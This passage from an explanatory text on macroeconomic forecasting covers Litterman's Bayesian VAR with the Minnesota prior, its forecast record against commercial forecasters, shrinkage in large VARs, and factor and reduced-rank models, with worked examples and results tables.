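Litterman therefore kept the best λ and forecast the next four years. At each date, the statistical methods used only the data that professional forecasters had at the time. The alternatives included an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and forecast errors, and the published forecasts of Chase Econometrics, a commercial forecaster. The table gives the mean squared errors he reported for forecasts five quarters ahead, with 33 forecasts for each method.

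| Method | Output growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR with the Minnesota prior | 2.96 | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| Separate autoregressions | 3.66 | 3.53 | 0.57 |
| ARIMA models | 3.18 | 2.21 | 1.07 |
| Chase Econometrics | 3.88 | 2.78 | 1.20 |

The VAR was the most accurate for output growth and inflation, but a simple autoregression was slightly better for unemployment at every reported horizon. A second commercial forecaster, Data Resources, did a little better than the VAR for output growth and unemployment two quarters ahead, and a little worse for inflation.

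This is better evidence than the first test, because λ came from earlier data. It still isn't a true forecasting record, because Litterman did the work in 1979, when he already knew what had happened in most of those years.

### Five years of published forecasts

From May 1980, Litterman published monthly forecasts from a six-series version of the model, with θ raised to 0.3. The first forecast had unemployment rising from 6.1% to above 11% by the end of 1982. Three leading commercial forecasters, Chase, Data Resources and Wharton, expected a peak between 7.5% and 8.2%. Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982.

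One striking success proves little, so Litterman compared all the forecasts up to May 1985. The table shows RMSEs for his model and for the most accurate of the three commercial forecasters in each case. The errors are in percentage points for unemployment and in percent of the actual level for the other series. "One quarter ahead" means the quarter in progress when the forecasters published.

| Series | Forecaster | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
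|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | Litterman's VAR | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.96 |
| Real GNP | Best commercial | 0.70 | 2.47 | 3.48 |
| Unemployment | Litterman's VAR | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.70 |
| Unemployment | Best commercial | 0.21 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| GNP deflator | Litterman's VAR | 0.49 | 2.97 | 8.03 |
| GNP deflator | Best commercial | 0.34 | 1.33 | 4.21 |

The commercial forecasters were better at judging the current quarter, when they could draw on news the model did not include. A year ahead, the VAR's error for real GNP was about a quarter smaller than that of its best competitor, but its error for the price level was more than twice as large. Karlsson adds that the VAR's forecasts of the Treasury bill rate were also among the worst.

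To judge how much of this might be luck, Litterman generated 100 artificial histories from his estimated model and repeated the forecasting exercise on each, which gave a standard error for each RMSE. The VAR's disadvantage on the price level was more than two standard errors at every horizon. Its advantage on real GNP was between one and two standard errors at four to seven quarters ahead and less at other horizons, so it is less well established.

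He also counted how often each forecaster came closest to the actual figure. The VAR did so for 34.8% of 1,604 forecasts, more than any of the other three. This count overstates the VAR's relative accuracy because the commercial forecasts tended to be similar, and when several of them beat the VAR, only one was counted as closest. If the commercial forecasts had been identical and no more accurate than the VAR's, the VAR would have come closest about half the time.

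The record shows that Litterman's small model, with no human adjustment, could compete with the leading commercial services. Those services charged thousands of dollars a year and adjusted their models' forecasts by judgment, while his model ran in about three minutes on a personal computer.

### What went wrong with inflation

Sims, who took over the forecasts in 1986, found that the model kept projecting inflation at its long-run average, even after many consecutive errors in the same direction. The prior may have contributed because it was centred on a random walk with constant drift for the price level, which makes expected inflation equal to that drift, whatever inflation has been recently. A prior centred on a random walk for the inflation rate would have made the latest rate the starting point instead.

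Litterman responded by adding commodity prices, the dollar and stock prices to the model. Sims judged this not entirely successful, and by then the model was also making a run of errors in the same direction for real GNP. Litterman had already let the coefficients change over time. In 1987 Sims redesigned the model so that the typical size of the shocks could change too, and found that the new version fitted best when the coefficients changed much more than Litterman had allowed. In a retrospective test on data from 1949 to 1992, the redesigned model was more accurate than a simpler version with fixed coefficients and a fixed typical shock size when forecasting the GNP deflator two years ahead, with a Theil coefficient of 0.27 compared with 0.43. It was less accurate for real GNP, with 0.67 compared with 0.60.

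The basic settings of the prior hardly changed. When Sims fitted them to data up to 1987, the overall tightness was 0.17 and the factor for other series was 0.19, both close to the 0.2 that Litterman had used in 1979.

### The objection that the prior has no economic theory

Litterman wrote that the Minnesota prior "is not derived from a particular economic theory." The same rules would apply to rainfall or to the populations of several species, and many economists would object that the prior has no economics in it. Litterman replied that it describes what economists know more accurately than the alternatives do.

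His example was the investment equation in the Data Resources model, based on a theory by Dale Jorgenson. In that theory, investment depends on expected output, so anything that helps to predict output should matter for investment. But the equation represents expected output by a fixed combination of past output and leaves out everything else that might affect expectations. In Bayesian terms, this also amounts to a strange prior, one of complete ignorance about the variables in the theory and complete certainty that all others have no effect.

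There are also many theories of investment and of business cycles, and most economists would see some validity in several of them. Litterman argued that an economist who gave weight to a dozen theories would end up with vague beliefs about a wide range of variables. A prior that keeps every variable and treats most effects as probably small represents those beliefs better than an equation built on one theory. He added that forecasters should impose any relationships they know to hold.

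He conceded that one could object to assuming complete ignorance about the constants and to centring the prior on a random walk. For output growth, he thought a prior mean below 1 might work better. He expected this to matter little, because the prior is loosest on those coefficients and the data would largely determine them. The later trouble with inflation suggests he was too optimistic.

Theory supports the random walk for some series. If investors could predict a change in the price of a stock or a currency, their trading would move the price at once, so short-run changes should be close to unpredictable. Doan and colleagues set a much tighter prior for stock prices for this reason, and Sims did the same for stock prices, commodity prices and the dollar.

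Economists have also tested the objection by replacing the random walk with a prior based on theory. Ingram and Whiteman (1994), in *Supplanting the 'Minnesota' prior*, derived one from a real business cycle model, in which the economy fluctuates because rational households and firms respond to changes in productivity. They found that this prior could improve forecasts, as the random-walk prior does. Reviewing this work, Diebold (2016), in *Shrinking VAR's Toward Theory*, concluded that theory-based priors sometimes forecast slightly better than the Minnesota prior and sometimes slightly worse, depending on the data, the series and the horizon.

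Diebold also observed that "almost all shrinkage directions improve forecasts." This supports Litterman on the practical question, since forecasters can benefit from shrinkage without a theory. But it makes the prior's success only weak evidence that economic series behave like random walks, because a prior with a quite different centre might have produced forecasts about as good.

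## Shrinkage in systems with many series

Litterman's published forecasts came from a model with six series, and most Bayesian VARs remained about that size for more than two decades afterwards. *Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Chan, 2019) attributes this to concern about the number of coefficients and to limited computing power. When Litterman built a model with 40 series, he also restricted some coefficients to zero, so that each equation included only about ten of the series.

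Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) showed in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions* that Bayesian VARs need not stay small, contrary to earlier belief. Shrinkage is enough on its own if the forecaster tightens the prior as the system grows. They estimated their largest model, with 131 series and 1,704 coefficients in each equation, from ten years of monthly data at a time. With a tight prior, the data in effect determine only a small number of those coefficients.

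### The effective number of coefficients

Ridge regression is the simplest case, because it pulls every coefficient toward zero with the same penalty, κ. For one equation, the estimate is

b = (X′X + κI)⁻¹X′y

where I is a table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the earlier formula for the posterior mean, with a prior mean of zero and the same prior standard deviation τ for every coefficient, so κ = σ²/τ². A tighter prior therefore means a larger κ.

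We can recombine correlated regressors into uncorrelated ones, as before. Let d be the sum of squares of one such combination over the sample. These sums are the eigenvalues of X′X. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate for each combination by d/(d + κ), so it hardly changes the estimate for a combination that varied a lot and shrinks the estimate for one that barely varied almost to zero. The effective number of coefficients is the sum of these factors:

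k_eff = Σ d/(d + κ)

Without a penalty, every factor is 1 and the sum is k.

Suppose two regressors each have an average square of 1 over 100 quarters and a correlation of 0.9. Then d is 190 for the combination in which they move together and 10 for the one in which they move apart. If the shock variance is 1 and τ is 0.2, then κ is 25. The factors are 190/215 = 0.88 and 10/35 = 0.29, which sum to an effective number of 1.17 coefficients. If the regressors were uncorrelated, both factors would be 0.8 and the effective number would be 1.6.

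The effective number also replaces k in the formula for the forecast error. Shrinking a single coefficient by the best factor s added sσ²/T to the expected squared error. In the same way, each combination adds (σ²/T) × d/(d + κ) on average if the prior describes the true coefficients correctly. The expected squared forecast error is therefore

σ²(1 + k_eff/T)

provided that the regressors keep moving as they did in the sample.

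An invented equation has 400 regressors, each with an average square of 1, and 100 quarters of data. At most 100 combinations of the regressors can have varied independently in the sample. Suppose five of these are movements that many of the series share, with d = 4,200 each, and the other 95 have d = 200 each. The remaining 300 combinations did not vary, so the prior sets their effects to zero. The table assumes a shock variance of 1.

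| Penalty κ | Prior standard deviation τ | Factor for the 5 shared movements | Factor for the other 95 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.071 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 52.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 19.9 |
| 4,200 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 6.8 |

With κ = 1,000, the 400 coefficients are equivalent to about 20 unshrunk ones, and estimating them raises the expected squared error by about 20%. The true increase would be somewhat larger, because new data will also vary in some of the 300 directions that the sample did not cover. The forecast keeps most of the effect of the shared movements. If the useful information were in the other 95 combinations, shrinkage would remove most of it.

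The same calculation works for the Minnesota prior once the forecaster rescales each regressor by the prior standard deviation of its coefficient and measures each coefficient from its prior mean instead of from zero.

### Why the prior must tighten as series are added

Keeping λ at 0.2 while adding series makes the prior increasingly implausible. Bańbura and colleagues gave the coefficients on other series' lags the same prior standard deviation as those on a series' own lags, λ/l at lag l, apart from the adjustment for units. Suppose that the series were uncorrelated and varied only as much as their shocks. Under this prior with 13 lags, the past of two other series would contribute an expected variance of about 0.13σ² to the forecast, where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable shocks to the series being forecast. With 130 other series, the contribution would be about 8.2σ², far more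 than the variance of the shocks.

The effective number shows the same problem. If the forecaster in the last example adds 400 more regressors that resemble the first 400, every nonzero d doubles. With κ still at 1,000, the effective number rises from 19.9 to 31.6, even though the sample length is unchanged. Doubling κ to 2,000 brings it back to 19.9.

The tighter prior does not weaken the shared movements, whose factor is again 0.81. When many series contain the same information, the forecast can use it through many small coefficients. If a hundred series rise and fall together, a coefficient of 0.01 on each has the same effect as a coefficient of 1 on one of them. Bańbura and colleagues relied on a 2008 theoretical result of this kind, which two of them had derived with De Mol. It applies to data that are strongly collinear, as macroeconomic series usually are. Tightening would harm the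 forecast more if each new series had a separate effect.

### Forecasts from 3, 7, 20 and 131 series

Bańbura and colleagues used monthly US data from 1959 to 2003 and 13 lags. Their smallest VAR contained employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The seven-series model added commodity prices, the money stock and two measures of bank reserves. The 20-series model included other major aggregates, such as industrial production, unemployment and stock prices, and the largest model added mainly sectoral and financial detail.

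To set λ, they estimated the three-series VAR by least squares on data from the 1960s and measured its average fit to the three series. For each larger system, they chose the λ that gave the same average fit to those three series in the same period. The chosen values were 0.262 for 7 series, 0.108 for 20 and 0.035 for 131. They then kept λ fixed and forecast up to the end of 2003, re-estimating the coefficients each month from the latest ten years of data.

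The table shows mean squared forecast errors relative to those of a random walk with drift. A value of 0.49 corresponds to an RMSE 30% smaller than the benchmark's. The versions shown include a loose prior on the sums of the coefficients, except for the three-series model, which has no effective shrinkage.

| Series | Months ahead | 3 series | 7 series | 20 series | 131 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
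| Employment | 1 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Employment | 12 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Consumer prices | 12 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Federal funds rate | 12 | 2.59 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The largest model was the most accurate or tied for most accurate in every row. It also generally did better than a small VAR with a few common factors added, the usual alternative for datasets this large.

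The first column exaggerates the benefit of adding series, because the three-series VAR had 40 freely estimated coefficients per equation and only ten years of data. When Bańbura and colleagues let the Schwarz criterion choose the VAR's lag length, its relative squared error one month ahead fell from 1.14 to 0.73 for employment and from 0.89 to 0.55 for consumer prices. Most of the apparent gain for prices therefore came from the small model's excess coefficients, but a large gain from adding series remains for employment.

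In the seven-series system, least squares with all 13 lags produced a relative squared error of 7.56 for employment one month ahead and 22.3 twelve months ahead. Shrinkage reduced these figures to 0.67 and 1.21, even without the prior on sums. Using fewer lags, chosen by the Schwarz criterion, gave 0.76 and 0.82, so it worked about as well as shrinkage here.

The prior on sums mattered most for the interest rate in the larger systems. Dropping it raised the relative squared error twelve months ahead from the table's 0.93 to 1.48 with 20 series, and from 0.92 to 1.93 with 131.

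### Where the gains level off

For prices and the interest rate, the model with 20 series was almost as good as the one with 131. Koop (2011), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, found a similar pattern in quarterly US data from 1959 to 2008. He compared systems of 3, 20, 40 and 168 series, each with four lags, and used separate regressions for each horizon instead of iterated forecasts. The table shows the mean squared errors of his forecasts from 1970 onwards, relative to a random walk, for the type of prior that Bańbura and colleagues used.

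| Series | Quarters ahead | 3 series | 20 series | 40 series | 168 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Output growth | 4 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Interest rate | 4 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement came from expanding the model to 20 series. The last group Koop added consisted mostly of components of aggregates already in the model, such as parts of industrial production, which may explain why it helped so little.

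Even expanding a system to about 20 series does not always help. *Bayesian VARs* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2012) compared systems of 7 and 18 monthly US series over 1986 to 2010. The smaller system was more accurate in only 38% of the combinations of series and horizon, but it forecast the federal funds rate so much better that its average accuracy was slightly higher.

The largest systems can also give inaccurate estimates of forecast uncertainty. Koop scored each method by the probability density its forecasts assigned to the actual outcomes. For inflation one quarter ahead, two versions of the 168-series model had similar squared errors, 0.33 and 0.28 of the benchmark's, but the first assigned less than half as much density to the outcome in a typical quarter. It estimated all 14,196 variances and covariances of the shocks, which made its forecast distributions too wide. The second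 used Litterman's simpler treatment, which ignores correlations between the shocks. This difference matters to an organisation that publishes probabilities, such as the probability of a recession, rather than only a central forecast.

### Choosing the tightness

The rule that Bańbura and colleagues used makes systems of different sizes comparable, but it is not designed to produce the best forecasts. It matches the fit of an unrestricted three-series VAR, which probably overfitted the 1960s data. They report that other target fits gave similar results, as long as the in-sample squared error stayed above half that of the random walk.

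Litterman, like Doan and colleagues, had instead searched for the settings that would have produced the best forecasts in the past. This method optimises forecast accuracy at whatever horizon the forecaster cares about. But it needs many years of past forecasts, and a few unusual episodes in those years can heavily influence the result.

A common alternative is to choose the λ with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data averaged over all the coefficient values that the prior allows. Its logarithm is the sum of the log densities that the model would have assigned to each period's data using only earlier periods. The marginal likelihood therefore measures accuracy one period ahead throughout the sample, including whether the margins of error were the right size. A very loose prior lowers it by allowing extreme coefficients, which make the early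 forecasts too uncertain, and a very tight prior lowers it if the data contain effects that the prior rules out.

In the earlier example of twenty uncorrelated regressors, each least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the coefficients have a prior standard deviation of τ, the estimates have a variance of τ² + 0.01. The marginal likelihood is highest when this variance equals the average squared estimate. If that average is 0.0125, the best τ² is 0.0025, so τ is 0.05. But with only twenty estimates, the average has a standard error of about 0.004, so the data provide little information about τ. Twenty such equations with the same τ would provide 400 estimates, and the standard error would fall to about 0.0009. A large system can therefore make the right degree of shrinkage easier to find, even though it makes the individual coefficients harder to estimate.

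Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, developed this approach by placing a vague prior on the tightness, λ. The forecaster can then average over plausible values of λ, giving more weight to those with a higher marginal likelihood.

Carriero and colleagues tested how much choosing the best single value of λ improves forecasts. In their 18-series system, choosing λ by marginal likelihood gave 0.15 at every date and reduced the RMSE by an average of only 1.4% compared with the usual default of 0.2. Choosing the lag length this way instead gave a gain of about 3%, and choosing both gave 3.3%. With seven series, the selected λ was equal to the default.

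The default does well in systems of this size partly because forecasters originally chose it by looking at forecasts of similar data. Carriero and colleagues caution that it may not suit models with 50 or 100 series. The value of 0.035 that Bańbura and colleagues used for 131 series supports this warning, although they chose it by a different rule.

A single λ shrinks the coefficients on a series' own lags and on those of other series alike, whereas Litterman shrank the latter more. In Koop's system of 20 series, choosing two tightness settings instead of one reduced the relative squared error for inflation one quarter ahead from 0.30 to 0.28, but raised it from 0.56 to 0.58 for output growth and from 0.51 to 0.54 for the interest rate. The version with two settings also treated the shocks as uncorrelated. When Koop allowed correlation among the shocks to the three main series, the figures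 became 0.27 for inflation, 0.55 for output growth and 0.52 for the interest rate.

Carriero and colleagues separated the two effects. Treating the shocks as uncorrelated raised the average RMSE by 10.6% relative to the standard version, which had correlated shocks and a single λ. Adding extra shrinkage on the lags of other series cut the increase to 0.9%.

Combining extra shrinkage with correlated shocks requires the joint estimation that Litterman avoided. For the 131-series model, the standard method would have to invert a matrix with 223,224 rows, compared with 1,704 when every equation has the same prior apart from scale. Gefang, Koop and Poon (2019) note in *Variational Bayesian Inference in Large Vector Autoregressions with Hierarchical Shrinkage* that computation limited the choice of prior in large VARs, even though shrinkage is vital there.

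The most flexible priors use the data to determine how much to shrink each coefficient. Koop tested one called stochastic search variable selection. It gives each coefficient two possible priors, a narrow one that holds it close to zero and a wide one that leaves it almost unrestricted, each with a prior probability of one half. A simulation then draws many combinations of these choices, drawing those that the data support more often, and the forecast averages over the draws.

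In a second version, the wide option was the common Minnesota prior, so the data could only add shrinkage to it. The table compares both versions with the ordinary common prior for forecasts four quarters ahead.

| Series | Prior | 3 series | 20 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Common tightness | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Output growth | Choice for each coefficient | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Output growth | Choice combined with Minnesota prior | 0.84 | 0.67 |
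| Inflation | Common tightness | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Inflation | Choice for each coefficient | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Inflation | Choice combined with Minnesota prior | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Interest rate | Common tightness | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Interest rate | Choice for each coefficient | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Interest rate | Choice combined with Minnesota prior | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The free choice worked well with 13 coefficients per equation but badly with 81. With a prior probability of one half, the expected number of almost unshrunk coefficients is about 40 of the 81, far too many for the length of the sample. The Minnesota prior mostly corrected this. The table also weakens the case for large systems, because three series with a suitable prior were enough to produce the best or nearly the best forecasts of inflation and the interest rate a year ahead.

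**A criterion for misspecified models.** The marginal likelihood suits a forecaster who believes that the VAR is correct and needs forecasts one period ahead. If the model is only an approximation, the λ that works best one month ahead may not work best a year ahead. The horizon-specific criterion of González-Casasús and Schorfheide avoids this problem. It has the form

T × (average squared error within the sample, h periods ahead) + 2 × (penalty)

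with weights for the different series. The penalty measures how closely the shrunken estimates follow the chance variation in the unrestricted ones. For one equation, one period ahead and with a constant shock variance, it works out at σ² times the effective number of coefficients. In that case, the criterion resembles Akaike's, with the effective number in place of the full count.

In the example with 400 regressors, loosening the penalty κ from 1,000 to 200 raises the effective number of parameters from 19.9 to 52.3. The criterion improves only if the looser penalty lowers the average squared residual by more than 2σ² × 32.4/100, or about 0.65σ².

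The forecaster can also use the criterion to choose between iterated and direct forecasts, and the choice can differ by horizon. In the simulations of González-Casasús and Schorfheide, the criterion worked much better than the marginal likelihood for choosing the degree of shrinkage when the VAR was misspecified. But it is right only on average. They show that its random error does not disappear even in a very long sample, so it can still lead to the wrong tightness in any one case.

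### Changing volatility and the observations of 2020

The methods so far mostly assume that the typical size of each shock stays the same. But US macroeconomic data became calmer after 1984 and extremely volatile during the pandemic. When Carriero and colleagues estimated their model from only the latest 11 years of data instead of the full history, the forecast distributions tended to improve but the central forecasts did not. They thought changes in volatility before the pandemic might explain this.

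A few extreme months can do more damage. Suppose a regressor has an average square of 1 over 400 ordinary months and its estimated coefficient is 0.1. In the next month the regressor is −30 and the outcome is +15, as in a collapse followed by a partial rebound. Adding this one month reverses the sign of the least-squares estimate, from 0.1 to (40 − 450)/(400 + 900) = −0.32.

A single extreme shock can distort the choice of tightness, λ. Under a normal distribution, a shock of z standard deviations lowers the log density by z²/2. One shock of 20 standard deviations lowers it by 200, as much as 400 ordinary months combined. A λ that reduced this shock from 20 to 19 standard deviations would raise the log marginal likelihood by 19.5, enough to outweigh somewhat worse forecasts in all the other months. Re-estimating the shock variance reduces this effect but makes forecasts for calm periods look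 too uncertain.

One remedy is to let the size of the shocks vary. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model of 25 monthly US series. The typical size of each underlying shock drifts over time (stochastic volatility), and a separate scale factor can absorb a single extreme month. Without this factor, the model could fit such a month only by raising the typical size of the shock, which would then fall gradually and keep the margins of error too wide for some time.

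These features give extreme observations less weight in the estimates. In the example, if the model treats the shock in the extreme month as 20 times its usual size, that month gets a weight of 1/400 and the estimate stays at about 0.097.

Chan and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that both features matter for macroeconomic data. They combine these features with a prior that adapts its shrinkage to the data. They also treat interest rates at their lower bound as censored, because a rate that stays near zero for years does not behave like the other series. Their method requires more computation and is practical for up to about 30 series with 750 observations, far fewer series than in the largest VARs with constant volatility.

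A simpler correction may be enough for central forecasts. González-Casasús and Schorfheide point out that these forecasts do not depend directly on the current shock variance, but changes in the variance affect the precision of the coefficients and therefore the penalty in their criterion. They suggest estimating separate variances for periods such as the pandemic and using them in the penalty.

Extreme observations also make it harder to compare models by the density they gave to the outcomes. In most models with changing volatility, the forecaster has to approximate this density by averaging over simulated coefficient values. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that a few simulated values dominate the average when the outcome is an outlier. The estimated log density then varies widely from one simulation to the next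 and is too low on average, sometimes by enough to change which model ranks first. The problem tends to be worse in systems with many series.

One recommendation is to compute the marginal likelihood for the full sample and for the initial training period, then subtract the log of the second from the log of the first. In principle, this gives the same score with much less simulation error. Even the exact score can depend heavily on a few months, so a forecaster who tests models on data that include 2020 should also check the ranking without those months.

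## Common factors and low-rank restrictions

A tight prior works in a system of 131 series largely because the series rise and fall together. A forecaster can also build this pattern into the model by assuming that each series depends on the others only through a few common components. The number of coefficients then grows in proportion to the number of series instead of with its square.

### Index models

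Sims and Sargent worked on common-factor models before Sims recommended VARs. Economists had long spoken of a common business cycle, and Sims and Sargent's 1977 paper gave the idea a statistical form by extending factor analysis to time series. Factor analysis treats each series as the sum of its responses to a few unobserved common factors and a component of its own. In the related observable index model, each index is a weighted sum of the series themselves.

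With one index, f(t) = w₁y₁(t) + … + wₙyₙ(t), the equation for series i is

yᵢ(t) = cᵢ + aᵢ₁ f(t−1) + … + aᵢₚ f(t−p) + eᵢ(t)

This is still a VAR, in which the coefficient on lag l of series j in equation i is aᵢₗwⱼ. These coefficients can all be nonzero, but they depend on far fewer numbers than in an unrestricted VAR. Sims's six-series model had 144 lag coefficients. With one index, it would have 29 free parameters, made up of 24 a's and five weights, since only the relative sizes of the six weights matter.

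Litterman (1982), in *A Use of Index Models in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, applied the observable version to forecasting. He used a prior that could impose the index structure with more or less weight, and measured the benefit out of sample. Like the Minnesota prior, this prior treats departures from the simple model as unlikely instead of ruling them out.

### Forecasting with principal components

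The best-known factor method treats the factors as unobserved and estimates them from a large panel of data. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), Stock and Watson used 215 monthly US series to forecast eight of the main ones.

1. Prepare the series. Take logarithms and month-to-month changes where necessary to remove trends, then scale each series to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Stock and Watson also dropped extreme values, which they mostly attributed to coding errors or events such as strikes.

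2. Extract the factors. If xᵢ(t) is the value of series i in month t, choose the q factors F and the weights λ that minimise

   Σᵢ Σₜ [xᵢ(t) − λᵢ₁F₁(t) − … − λᵢqFq(t)]²

The solution is the first q principal components of the panel. The first component is the weighted sum of the series with the largest variance, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier components.

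3. Regress the target on the factors and its own recent values:

   y(t+h) = c + b₁F₁(t) + … + bqFq(t) + g₁y(t) + g₂y(t−1) + … + e(t+h)

   Here y(t+h) stands for growth over the next h months, so this is a direct forecast.

4. Put the latest factors and the latest values of the target into the estimated equation.

With two factors and six values of the target, the forecasting equation has nine coefficients, whether the panel contains 20 series or 2,000.

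The factors are estimated, but averaging over many series makes the estimates accurate. Suppose each series is the sum of one common factor and its own independent noise, both with a variance of 1. The factor accounts for 50% of the variance of a single series, 91% of the variance of an average of ten, and 98% for an average of 50. Stock and Watson, in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, prove that as the numbers of series and periods grow, forecasts made with the estimated factors approach those made with the true factors.

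In this example, going from 50 series to 200 raises the factor's share only from 98% to 99.5%. Boivin and Ng (2006) cite a similar finding by Watson, from actual forecasts, that adding series beyond about 50 brings smaller gains.

Factor forecasts are closely related to shrinkage. In the earlier example with 400 regressors and 100 quarters of data, only 100 combinations of the regressors varied in the sample, five of them shared movements. A ridge penalty of 1,000 multiplied the estimated effects of the shared movements by 0.81 and those of the other 95 combinations by 0.17. A regression on the first five principal components multiplies the former by 1 and the latter by 0. It estimates five coefficients, compared with an effective number of 19.9 for the ridge regression, but loses any useful information in the other 95 combinations. Principal components are ranked by how much of the panel's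 variation they explain, and one that explains little may still predict the target well.

### How accurate factor forecasts were

Stock and Watson made forecasts for 1970 to 1998, re-estimating the factors and equations every month from earlier data. The table shows the mean squared errors of their twelve-month-ahead forecasts, relative to those of an autoregression. The VAR had four lags of three series, and the leading-indicator model used variables already known to be good predictors. For the "factors chosen" column, they used the Schwarz criterion to select the numbers of factors and lags at each date. For the last two columns, they fixed the number of factors and used the criterion to select only the number of lags of the target.

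| Series | VAR | Leading indicators | Factors chosen | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Personal income | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Employment | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Consumption deflator | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
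| Consumer prices excluding food and energy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Producer prices | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For industrial production, the chosen factors reduced the RMSE by about 25% compared with the autoregression. One factor alone did not help forecast the four measures of real activity, but two gave most of the gain. The first factor mainly follows output and employment, and the second follows interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation. For inflation, one factor was enough, but the forecasts also had to include past inflation. Without it, the relative squared error for consumer prices was 1.30.

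The gains are uncertain. The 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, so even this large improvement is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. The 0.64 for consumer prices has a standard error of 0.15. Fixing the number of factors also involves some hindsight, since nobody in 1970 knew that one factor would work best for inflation and two for output. But the leading indicators also benefited from hindsight, because Stock and Watson had chosen them partly for their forecasting record over the previous two decades.

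These results are weak evidence about profligate parameterization. The VAR in the comparison had only 13 coefficients per equation and at least ten years of monthly data, so estimation error was probably not its main problem. The factor forecasts seem to have done better because they used information from many more series. A large Bayesian VAR can use the same information, and in the tests by Bańbura and colleagues it generally forecast more accurately than a small VAR with factors added.

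Two years ahead, the relative squared error for industrial production was still 0.57, while the VAR and the leading indicators did slightly worse than the autoregression. By contrast, *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* finds no evidence that factor models extend the horizon at which forecasts of growth in real output and investment have any value, though they do improve these forecasts at short horizons.

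### Reduced-rank VARs

Stock and Watson forecast one series at a time, whereas an index model with several indexes forecasts the whole system. Such a model is a VAR whose coefficient tables have restricted rank. The rank of a table of numbers is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a combination of the others. If every series depends on the past only through q indexes, each row of each lag's table is a combination of the same q rows, which contain the indexes' weights.

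A VAR with 50 series and four lags has 50 × 50 × 4 = 10,000 lag coefficients. With three indexes, each equation has 3 × 4 = 12 coefficients, which makes 600. The indexes also need 3 × 50 = 150 weights, but nine of these are redundant, because replacing the three indexes with three different combinations of them would leave the forecasts unchanged. The total is 741. Cubadda (2025), in *VAR Models With An Index Structure*, gives the general formula for n series, p lags and q indexes:

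nq(p + 1) − q²

That is about 15 coefficients per equation. With 160 quarters of data, the approximate formula for estimation error implies that the expected squared error one quarter ahead rises by roughly 9%. An unrestricted equation would have 201 coefficients including the constant, more than the number of observations, so least squares would have no unique solution.

To estimate the model, the forecaster can guess the weights, calculate the indexes, and use least squares to find how each series responds to them. The forecaster then holds those responses fixed and runs a second regression to get better weights, repeating the two regressions until the estimates barely change. Unlike principal components, the resulting indexes are chosen for their ability to predict.

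The restriction also applies to a series' own past, which is often its best predictor, so Cubadda and Barbara Guardabascio gave each series its own lags in addition to the indexes. This raises the parameter count in the 50-series example from 741 to 941. Cubadda reports that this version outperformed well-known forecasting methods in systems of 4 to 40 series. In a later study of 25 quarterly US series, an index model whose coefficients and shock sizes could change over time was among the best at forecasting three key variables. Letting the coefficients change did not clearly improve the central forecasts when the shock sizes could already change. Cubadda co-wrote both studies, so comparisons by others would be useful.

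### As many series as quarters

*Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (Dunson, 2026) applies a rank restriction to 100 US series with only 100 quarters of data, from 1996 to 2020. With one lag, the model has 10,000 coefficients, and a rank of three reduces that number to 591.

In a smaller version with 29 series, Dunson tried shrinkage alone, using a prior that pulled each coefficient toward zero. Most of the coefficient sets that the prior and the data supported still implied explosive growth, even though Dunson had transformed the data to remove trends. Restricting the rank removed this problem, but the residuals were still correlated with their own previous values because a table of rank three cannot give every series its own degree of persistence. In the 29-series version, the average correlation was 0.18 with the restriction and 0.08 without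 it.

Dunson had to fix the rank in advance because methods for estimating it were unreliable with so few quarters of data. Changing the rank to two or four made little difference to the results.

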